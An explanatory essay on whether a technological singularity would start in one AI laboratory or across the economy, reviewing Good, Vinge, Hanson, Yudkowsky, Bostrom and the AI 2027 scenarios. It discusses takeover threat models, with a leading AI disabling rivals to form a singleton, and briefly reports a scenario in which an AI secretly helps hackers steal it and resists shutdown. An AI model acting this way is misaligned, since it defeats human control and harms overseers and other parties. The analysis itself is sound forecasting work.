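# Would a Technological Singularity Start in One Laboratory or Across the World?

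## What a singularity is and what it would mean for it to start in one place

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines smarter than people, advances too fast for people to foresee or follow. Writers usually propose that it would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, until progress that would have taken years takes months or less. Some writers expect this to begin inside one organisation, most likely a frontier laboratory (a company or institute that builds the most capable AI systems of its time), which would then outgrow the rest of the world. Others expect the whole economy to speed up together, or expect several largely separate explosions. These writers have often used the same words to mean different things.

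### Several meanings of one word

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one, after which he expected "an explosive development in science". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and predicted that such machines would design all later machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. His argument leaves open how soon a second ultraintelligent machine would follow the first and who would own it.

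Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this runaway a "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He knew that John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. He allowed that the singularity could begin in one place or across the world. It might surprise even the researchers who caused it, while they believed they were only adjusting some parameters. Or, if computer networks had spread widely enough, it might look as though machines everywhere had woken at once.

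In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson treats a singularity as a sudden jump in the growth rate of the whole economy, and he counts at least two so far. While people lived by hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and after the Industrial Revolution world output doubled about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson thinks machines could cause it by doing most mental work as well as people do, even if no machine were smarter than a person.

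A singularity in Hanson's sense is worldwide by definition, because it is a jump in the world's output. But it can start small. In his account, farming started with a few of the 4 million people then alive, whose communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of humanity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against treating a general economic speedup and Good's explosion as the same thesis. He points out that one can model the speedup without any agent smarter than a human.

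"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense: a quantity has a singularity if it grows to infinity within a finite time. This happens in some models of self-improving AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen to a real quantity. He takes the common view to be that reality would diverge from the model before the model reached infinity.

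Heads of AI companies now use the word "singularity" to describe the present. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity" in February 2025, and Sam Altman, who said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Researchers mostly prefer the narrower term "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, defines this as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition, like Good's, does not specify a place.

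### Four questions

"Would it start in one place?" tends to bring three other questions with it.

1. *Where does the process start?* "Place" here means a project, a group that works under one direction. A laboratory counts as one place even if its computers stand in five countries.
2. *Do the gains stay there?* That depends on diffusion: the spread of ideas, models and methods from the leader to others by sale, publication, copying, staff moves or theft.
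3. *How many independent processes are there?* Two explosions are independent if neither feeds on the other's improvements. A thousand firms that trade improvements every day take part in one process.
4. *Who ends up in control?*

An intelligence explosion could start in one laboratory and soon spread to others. Suppose one laboratory automates its own research in March. By the end of April, it has sold access to the new model, two of its engineers have joined competitors, and a dozen other firms are improving their systems at the same pace. Nobody could then tell from the firms' results where the explosion had started.

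Suppose that a singularity starts in ten laboratories in the same month, each with its own methods and secrets. In the third month, one of them finds a training method that the other nine miss, and by the fifth month it can shut the others down. It would be correct to say that this singularity started in many places, but that description leaves out one laboratory's power over the others, which would matter most to those nine.

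In a third scenario, AI firms in forty countries buy and copy one another's improvements, and no firm leads by more than a few weeks. Most people own no part of these firms, and machines can do any work they sell more cheaply. The process is global but excludes most people. Both sides of the debate take this case seriously. Yudkowsky remarks that newly discovered cognitive algorithms do not transfer easily to human brains, so people in a worldwide explosion could resemble a poor country whose laws keep foreign capital out. Hanson, in the IEEE Spectrum essay, allows that wages could fall too low for most people to live on. He adds that owners of land and businesses would grow rich very quickly, and that a small part of this wealth could keep humans in comfort. How bad exclusion is therefore depends on who owns what beforehand, which is a separate question from where the explosion starts.

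In the last case, a single authority gains control although neither side wins. Two governments each run a sealed programme, and both programmes produce an intelligence explosion. Frightened of each other, the governments merge their armed forces under a common authority that nobody can challenge. This creates what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) stresses that a singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It could arise from a technological lead or, without any winner, from growing support for solving global problems together.

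The answers do influence one another. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say that an explosion in AI software alone would probably concentrate power within one company or country. If the feedback also runs through chip design and production, they expect it to spread power across many countries and industries. Many writers assume such links when they should argue for them. Yudkowsky describes an "extremely local" and an "extremely global" takeoff, each with a matching answer to every question, but cautions that the answers might not correlate.

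Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, are less careful on this point. They reject the idea that "a single, titanic mind" will raise itself to godlike intelligence, and expect a plural, social explosion among billions of people and even more AI agents. Part of their evidence is that some reasoning models simulate a debate between several perspectives in their chain of thought. But those perspectives are all inside one model, so they don't show that the explosion would be spread across the world. A laboratory could run a million arguing agents in its own data centres and still be a single project that leaves everyone else behind.

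People may also wrongly assume that a singularity began wherever its effects appear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that many accounts treat a technological break and a transformation of society as one event. Society could even change first, if people start to act as though the technical threshold had already been crossed. Turmoil in every country would then be poor evidence that AI progress itself was widespread.

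### The full claim and its three parts

The strong version of the one-place view answers all four questions in the same direction. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes how its critics describe it. They say Bostrom and Yudkowsky envisioned a single AI, built by a single project, that explodes by itself and comes out able to dominate the world. According to Kokotajlo, the critics instead expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth among many projects that trade with and steal from each other and form coalitions against any frontrunner. The contrast is between a *local explosion*, which happens inside one project that starts with a small share of the world's resources and outgrows everyone else, and a *global explosion*, in which many projects trade or copy improvements and speed up together.

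"One point, then the whole Earth" is a conjunction:

1. One project starts an intelligence explosion first.
2. It outruns all the others before they can catch up.
3. It turns its lead into control over the rest of the world.

The claim is true only if all three of its parts are. For example, someone who gives the first part a probability of 60%, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third 60% if the first two are true should give the whole claim about 22%. These probabilities are conditional because the parts are not independent. A process rapid enough to put one project far ahead would also make control easier, so someone confident of the second part has some reason to give the third a higher probability.

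The first part may not be the easiest to settle, because an intelligence explosion need not have a clear starting point. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic put the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, while OpenAI and Google describe AI assistance in nearly all such work. If several companies automate gradually and at a similar pace, it may be unclear which was first. Outsiders might not find out anyway, since companies use these systems internally before anyone else sees them.

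The answer to the second part depends on what one means by a lead. The *lag* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The *capability gap* is the ratio between what the two can do at the same moment. Kokotajlo came to think that he had confused two such measures, and in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explains the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up the same ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows all the way up, while the delay stays at three seconds. (He measures distance in ideas, whereas the capability gap is a ratio, but the point about delay still applies.) So a laboratory's capability gap over its rivals can grow while their lag stays the same, and two people who disagree about whether "the lead is growing" can both be right.

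The third part involves Bostrom's other term, *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Kokotajlo says in the review that a holder might not take over, either because it is too cautious or too ethical to try, or because it tries and fails through bad luck. A company could also be stopped earlier, because even one that leads the world in AI may still depend on a government that can use force against it. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought others were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was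 to get away with seizing theirs.

But disproving one part would not prove that no project could ever take over. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who complain that readers mistake arguments about catastrophic AI risk for a single chain of events, when there are many possible paths. There are likewise several ways one party could take over. The laboratory that starts third might win, or a state might seize the leader's systems and use them itself. In either case, the conjunction would be false, but one party would still be in charge of the Earth.

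### Speed and locality

How fast a singularity happens and whether it starts in one place are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. According to AISafety.info's summary of their debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson both eventually expected very fast change but disagreed over whether it would come from one self-improving system or from a gradual, spread-out process. In Hanson's version, the economy doubles every month, which is about as fast as anything in this literature, without any single project driving it. A local singularity could also be slow, if one laboratory pulled ahead over ten years because nobody else could afford the computers.

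*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws a related distinction between how quickly AI capabilities improve and how quickly they transform the economy. If capabilities improved rapidly but the economy adopted them slowly, laboratories would change greatly in ways outsiders could hardly see. The review uses "diffusion" to mean this adoption by the economy, not spread to rivals. A competitor might copy a new training method in three weeks while hospitals take six years to use the result.

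The speed of progress affects whether a singularity starts in one place, because faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If a follower repeats the leader's path six months later and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower at any moment. If capability doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader 64 times as capable. For this reason, Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even against a rival only a few months behind. Yudkowsky considers an extreme case that he finds implausible, in which one trick delivers superintelligence within five seconds, and argues that no runner-up would happen to find the trick in the same five seconds. The capability gap depends just as much on the lag, however. If the leader's methods reach the follower within a week, the leader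 is less than 1.2 times as capable even when capability doubles every month.

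## The argument that it would start in one laboratory

Much of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson was about whether an intelligence explosion would stay inside one project. Of the two extreme scenarios in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, one local and one global, Yudkowsky leans toward the local one. It is a list of conditions about the AI industry and the technology. Put in order, they form an argument:

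1. Only a few projects lead the field.
2. They keep most of their research secret.
3. Their AI systems differ so much that an improvement to one is of little use to another.
4. One project makes a basic algorithmic advance that no other project has, and its AI becomes the first to cross the threshold of self-sustaining improvement.
5. This AI can expand onto much more hardware and still act as a single system with a single set of goals.
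6. Its abilities jump near the end of the process, so that a lead of only seven days becomes a gap its rivals cannot close.
7. Therefore, the leading AI can shut down or restrict its competitors, and a singleton results.

Yudkowsky meant this as one end of a range. A milder explosion that met only some of the conditions could still leave one project far ahead.

### What the premises mean

The number of projects affects the lag between the leader and the runner-up. If each project reached the threshold on a random date within the same two years, the leader's average lead would be six months with three projects, about two months with ten, and about a week with a hundred.

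Yudkowsky gives two precedents for secrecy. Hedge funds hide their trading methods to protect their profits. The physicist Leo Szilard did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions, because he feared what others might do with them. An AI laboratory could have either motive.

The premise that improvements do not transfer has held up less well. In 2013, AI researchers were using many incompatible approaches, and Yudkowsky thought an AI could more easily download a large dataset and learn from it than take over what another AI had learned. The leading laboratories have since converged on similar large neural networks. Engineers still cannot simply copy part of one model into another, but a training method that works in one laboratory will usually work in others.

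To explain the threshold, Yudkowsky describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction would die down if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was below 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction. The doubling was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

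For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. Above 1, progress sustains itself, and its speed depends on how long each round takes. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software could finish a round quickly, whereas one that needs new chip factories would have to wait years. (Yudkowsky adds that uranium is not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy.)

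Nobody knows where this threshold lies. Yudkowsky's median guess was that it is well above the ability of a program that optimizes other programs, but well below that of a very fast John von Neumann who could work on many things at once. Because this range is so wide, a project could cross the threshold without expecting to.

The premise about a single system rules out an AI that grows so large it splits into parts with their own goals. In Yudkowsky's global scenario, the AI splits because its parts cannot exchange information fast enough. He doubts that this must happen, and points out that insect colonies do not seem to have such conflicts.

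One of his examples of a late jump was the prediction of protein structures. An AI that mastered this might design new proteins, email the designs to laboratories that deliver within three days, and use the results to build molecular machines and then much faster computers. In his global scenario, nobody solves 90% of the protein problem before someone else has solved 88% of it. Actual events fit neither scenario well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem in 2020, far ahead of every other group, but within eight months a university team published a system that came close to it, and no runaway followed.

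### Why some leaders pull away

Yudkowsky's main evidence begins with a puzzle about countries. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should keep moving further ahead. But when he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. He attributes this to knowledge crossing borders, which let China easily import what richer countries had already discovered.

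Genetic improvements in hominids, the line that led to humans, could not spread to chimpanzees, and hominids moved further and further ahead. Better brains may also have sped up the evolution of still better brains. But even with that acceleration, Yudkowsky argues, hominids would not have got far ahead if their genes had kept spreading to other primates.

The comparison shows that compounding growth separates a leader from everyone else only if the leader's improvements stay with the leader. In this respect, AI laboratories seem more like countries than species, since they hire one another's staff and study one another's products.

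Hominids took millions of years to pull ahead of other species, and they could take that long because none of their improvements leaked. A laboratory would have to keep its methods secret only while the intelligence explosion lasted, so a faster explosion would require less secrecy.

Yudkowsky also cites hominid evolution as evidence that an explosion would be fast. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder to improve. He admits that this is a great simplification. He also argues that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in larger or faster brains. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expects it to improve much faster than people have. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but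 we can learn little from fossils about how hard it is to improve a mind that is already better than ours, which is where the late jump has to happen.

Yudkowsky's extreme case, a trick that gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds, shows how much the outcome depends on speed. In the earlier example of a hundred projects that would each succeed on a random date within two years, the leader is ahead by only a week on average, but the chance that a runner-up finds the trick within five seconds of the leader is about one in 125,000. If the trick took three months to work, about a dozen other projects would find it in the meantime. The finder would also have no reason to sell the trick, even if another company offered a billion dollars after one second, because waiting four more seconds would give the finder everything.

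If returns were high enough, the argument would therefore need almost none of its other premises. It would hardly matter how many projects there were or whether they had published their earlier work. As a possible exception, Yudkowsky suggests that even this AI might not dominate if large minds inevitably split into quarrelling parts.

Yudkowsky said he leaned toward a local explosion mainly because he expected large returns. He gave less weight to the incompatibility of AI systems, because Hanson had argued that successful techniques would make the systems more alike. He also conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their authors shared improvements. These points moved him "significantly toward thinking that the ecological scenario is not completely unthinkable", meaning the global one. He allowed that the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide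 which one happened. A project with enough money, computers and good researchers might then become a singleton in a world where open sharing would otherwise have prevented one.

### Comparing the lag with the length of the explosion

In this argument, Yudkowsky does not specify how fast an explosion must be for a given lead to matter. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the time separating rival projects with the length of the "takeoff", his word for the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thinks the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts if takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, but that several projects will probably go through it together if it lasts many years or decades.

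To get a sense of how long the lag might be, he looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
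| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the Soviet test of a two-stage bomb in November 1955. The 1953 device had a simpler design.)

The first two satellite launches were four months apart. If AI projects followed each other as closely and takeoff lasted two weeks, the leader would finish three and a half months before the follower started. In a ten-year takeoff, the follower would start four months after the leader, and their takeoffs would overlap for almost the whole decade.

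But rivals can go through takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in ability. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens when the one in front passes the top and speeds down the other side. The top of the hill represents what he calls the crossover, the point after which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. In one of his illustrations, an AI that had been doubling its ability every 18 months doubles it again in the 7.5 months after the crossover, and becomes a thousand times as capable within 18 months.

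Bostrom then considers a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower has been in takeoff for six months and is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and an opportunity to disable its competitors.

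So the leader will finish before the follower reaches the crossover as long as the lag is longer than the final stage, even if it is shorter than the whole takeoff. The final stage lasts three months in this example, and five of the six historical lags are longer than that. With the one-month lag from human spaceflight, the follower would be two months past its crossover when the leader finished, and would need one more month to finish. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead would be enough only if the final stage took less than a week.

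*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* is right that Bostrom's conclusion depends on the speed of the takeoff, but slightly wrong to treat a takeoff of days or hours as critical to it. The takeoff can last a year as long as its last part is quick.

### How good a guide the old races are

Bostrom's examples come from two governments building large physical machines, and he notes that lags have shortened over history. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, while the Industrial Revolution took only hundreds of years to spread around the world. But he doubts that the lag could shrink to nothing, because a rival that watches the leader closely might still need many months to switch to a better approach.

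Mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison to AI, because using them does not require a new factory. British government cryptographers had two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s. Academic researchers discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Secrecy gave the British a lead of several years, even though the academics needed little more than pencils and paper.

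Diffusion might also weaken as the leader pulls away, because a laboratory far behind might lack the technology to use the leader's discoveries. Bostrom adds that an AI could keep secrets better than a company, because rivals can bribe or hire a company's employees, while the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own. But a thief can copy an AI's files, and a single theft could give a rival the equivalent of the leader's entire research staff.

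Bostrom leaves open how big the leading project would be. If building the AI only requires getting a few basic principles right, a small team could do it, and he does not rule out a lone hacker. If the AI has many parts that people have to tune to work together, he expects a larger project. A small team would be more likely to make the last breakthrough if others had published most of the earlier work, so openness before the explosion could help it start within one small team.

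Kokotajlo paraphrases critics who doubt that a single project could ever out-innovate everyone else combined. After Bostrom's crossover, one project's AI does roughly that, at least for innovations that improve the AI itself. KatjaGrace points out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. The leader must therefore already have most of its lead when the final stage begins. This is consistent with the one-year example, where the lead stays at six months throughout.

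*Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, makes the case for a fast takeoff look weak. An AI might improve suddenly by using hardware or text that nobody had used before, but only once, and better hardware helps every software project. The remaining argument is that the effort going into the AI will grow enormously, first because people become interested in it and later because the AI does most of the work. If this growth does not happen inside one project, the final stage may not be quick or local.

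In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, Christiano agrees that very fast change would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such fast change, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another commenter had quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano notes that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. So the thousandfold gain in Bostrom's illustration might not be enough for a small project. A laboratory with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredfold increase by the same estimate.

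### A leader with rivals a few months behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument as a month-by-month story. The story is the five authors' best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive, made after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. The main Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

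OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI. Compute still grows at the normal rate, so overall progress speeds up less. The multiplier is 4 in March 2027, when OpenBrain's AI can already do the job of the best human programmer. It reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, and by December the AI surpasses the best people at every mental task. OpenBrain keeps its strongest systems to itself for most of this time, and few people outside the company know what they can do.

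DeepCent falls behind even though it has OpenBrain's best model. In February, Chinese spies and hackers steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. With the model and a supply of stolen research secrets, DeepCent is only two months behind by August. But its multiplier on algorithmic progress is then 10, against OpenBrain's 25. In a month at those rates, OpenBrain would make 25 months' worth of ordinary progress and DeepCent 10, which would widen the gap by 15 months' worth. In November, DeepCent is three months behind.

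The scenario thus shares Yudkowsky's late jump and much of his secrecy, but not his premise that improvements do not transfer. OpenBrain's model works well after China steals it. DeepCent's main handicap is that it has about 10% of the world's AI compute while OpenBrain has 20%, and it cannot steal data centres by hacking. *AI 2027* generalizes in its summary that once AI automates AI research, a lead of a few months will become a huge gap in capabilities. It predicts that the leading country will, by default, gain a decisive technological and military advantage.

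The two endings of *AI 2027* are less one-sided. In the ending where the race continues, OpenBrain's AI is far beyond human geniuses in every field by mid-2028, while DeepCent's is only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. The two AIs still make a deal and design a joint successor that inherits goals from both. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the American superintelligence is again stronger, but it gives the Chinese one some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. In both endings one project leads the explosion, but the weaker AI still has enough power to bargain, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that the leader could simply shut its rivals down.

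*AI 2027* is not independent evidence for a local explosion, because it assumes the size of the lead as part of its scenario. It also says that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the fast end, that progress would take about ten weeks, and OpenBrain would finish at about the time DeepCent started. At the slow end, it would take five years, and a lag of two or three months would matter much less.

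The same group, AI Futures Project, later imagined a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, the scenario puts two American rivals just one month behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain is still the first to build a superhuman AI researcher, but it soon loses its lead. Chinese hackers steal the AI with its secret help. The American government then orders OpenBrain to shut the AI down, and has most of the company's compute sold to a competitor formed from its two rivals. The scenario also assumes that the AI resists being shut down, so the smaller lag cannot explain all of the difference from the earlier scenario. It is still a plausible example of a laboratory that starts an intelligence explosion but doesn't stay ahead.

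### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends mostly on the late jump. If the jump takes days, a lead of a few weeks is enough, and the number of projects and the similarity of their systems matter little. If it takes years, the leader has to keep its improvements from spreading for that long. Hominids kept their advantage without trying, because chimpanzees could not acquire their genes. A laboratory would have to keep its advantage from competitors who can hire its staff, buy its products and steal its files.

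Having few projects, secrecy and incompatible systems would all help lengthen the lag between the first project and the next. These premises matter most when the jump takes months, as in Bostrom's one-year example and *AI 2027*, because the lag between serious rivals could easily be months too. The premise that one project crosses the threshold first adds little by itself, because some project almost certainly will, and the argument depends on how soon the next one follows.

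The late jump is the most important premise, and it has the weakest evidence. That evidence consists of an extrapolation from the fossil record, models whose authors assumed how hard improvement would be, and a scenario built on its authors' forecasts. Hanson rejects the premise because he expects progress to come from many small improvements that different projects find and trade.

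## The argument that it would happen across the whole economy

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their posts, along with a live debate from 2011 and some later essays, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion in an AI's power.) Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have enormous effects, but they disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

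### Hanson's argument

Hanson had been an AI researcher for nine years before he became an economist, and he draws on both fields. His case, which he developed until about 2016, goes roughly like this:

1. "Intelligence" is a name for being good at many different mental tasks, which depend on many specialised parts.
2. Most progress comes from small improvements to these parts, which many people find in many places.
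3. People who find an improvement usually gain more by selling it than by hiding it.
4. A small project that hides its improvements can therefore overtake the world only if it innovates faster than everyone else combined.
5. No small project has a plausible way to do this.
6. Therefore, AI will speed up the economy as a whole, and no single project will run away from it.

The first two premises come from how software works. A program combines modules, many of them adapted from older modules with slightly different purposes. Hanson thinks brains work much the same way. A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve its intelligence.

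Hanson compares minds to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city is organised. He imagines some very clever people who discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one, sell the land for trillions, and spend the money on a war machine. Nobody worries about this, because a city works well only when thousands of details are right, and no theory supplies them all at once.

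In the 2008 debate, Hanson called the small, modular parts of a system its "content" and its most basic design its "architecture". If AI improves mainly by gaining content, developers who share standards can trade it and improve together. A runaway project would need a series of powerful architectural insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it a million times as effective, which Hanson thought was far too little. An AI would have to grow by about ten orders of magnitude to get from one person's capacity to the whole world's, and by even more if it started well below one person. He put the total growth needed at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or at least 66 doublings.

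Yudkowsky thought a takeover required much less improvement. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could design molecular machines, which would supply the rest. That is between 7 and 20 doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough. The two men also disagreed about how many big insights remain to be found.

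The third premise is standard economics. A company that sells an improvement earns money to pay for the next one, and it gives up that income if it keeps the improvement secret. Better software may help people write still better software, but that feedback also works for everybody outside the project. Hanson argued in 1999 that futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient units, such as space colonies. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, he wrote, but groups that trade stay far ahead of them.

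To test the idea, Hanson looked for a real team that had tried to pull ahead by building tools that help build better tools. The closest example he knew of was led by Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed such a programme in 1962. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart was years ahead of nearly everyone and understood in detail what the tools would look like. But his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that such tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

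Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's project had been too weak, since a better mouse does little to help its inventor think of the next invention. This reply is fair, because Engelbart's failure is evidence about teams of people with better tools and only weak evidence about an AI that can rewrite the system it thinks with.

Hanson put his case most compactly in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy of emulated brains. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson says that a small team could overtake the world economy only by becoming better than everyone else at innovation, theft, or a mix of the two, and that the story reminds him of a comic-book villain with a secret laboratory. He then lists fifteen reasons to doubt it, including that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, that a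 few geniuses are not responsible for most research progress, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. One reader commented that Hanson's sources support these claims much less strongly than he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Hanson does allow that one group could make a sudden gain with a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain copied from a detailed scan. An emulation is nearly useless until it works, and then it can do whatever the person could do. If computers were already cheap when one group completed the first working emulation, that group could become enormously rich. This exception fits his argument because the emulation would provide all the thousands of parts at once.

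### The blacksmith and the Industrial Revolution

After reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson tried again to explain why he found it implausible that one project could invent superintelligence. He compared superintelligence to industry, which is in thousands of places, needs thousands of people to run it, and took thousands of inventions to create. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, that it would be very powerful, and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to command everyone in his city to bow down. Hanson thinks it is a similar mistake to picture one project inventing superintelligence.

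The example shows how a single noun can make many things sound like one object, but it works less well for a trained AI model than for a steel industry. Somebody can store a model as a set of files and run it in any suitable data centre, which nobody could have done with England's factories. One company may also own the model, even if thousands of people contributed the ideas and text that went into it.

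Hanson's historical evidence is that early adopters gained each time growth sped up, but their advantage seems to have shrunk from one jump to the next. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post from June 2008, he counts perhaps four earlier jumps in the growth rate: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to everyone else.

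He suggests three causes. One is that people have become better at sharing information, so a good idea can spread without its inventors displacing everybody else. Another is that trading partners depend on one another, which makes it harder for one to displace the others. The third is that faster growth gives a family line fewer generations in which to outbreed the rest, if a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double. With generations of 25 years, the economy took about 10,000 generations to double among hunter-gatherers, 36 among farmers, and less than one in the industrial age.

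This last cause could work the other way for AI because, as Hanson admits, it is sensitive to changes in generation time. If an AI could copy itself in an hour and the economy doubled every week, each doubling would contain 168 generations. That is more than in the farming era, when early adopters had the larger advantage.

A commenter on the post also objected that outsiders could easily see how farms and factories worked, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers. The comparison with Western Europe also gives the argument only limited support, because it shows that gains spread among neighbours who traded closely, not that they spread to the world. If the equivalent of Western Europe turned out to be one company and its suppliers, the same pattern would produce a local explosion.

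Hanson returned to the historical evidence in 2013, writing that dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth has sped up greatly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself is one more factor, so it would probably not cause another jump by itself. This is a reasonable starting point, but three events are few, and Hanson himself expects another jump. The history is more relevant to how widely the gains would spread than to whether the jump will happen.

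### Copies, general methods and secrets

Hanson's fifth premise is that a small project has no plausible way to out-innovate everyone else. Copying its AI might be one. A laboratory with one excellent AI researcher could run 100,000 copies as soon as it had enough computers, and give each a different speciality. The project would then have its own division of labour, which Hanson says only a large economy can provide. He answers that every AI team has the advantage of its AI being software, which is true once the other teams have an AI worth copying. If they get one a month later, the leader has 100,000 AI researchers for a month while the others have none. Copying therefore makes a lead more valuable, but the laboratory still has to get that lead some other way.

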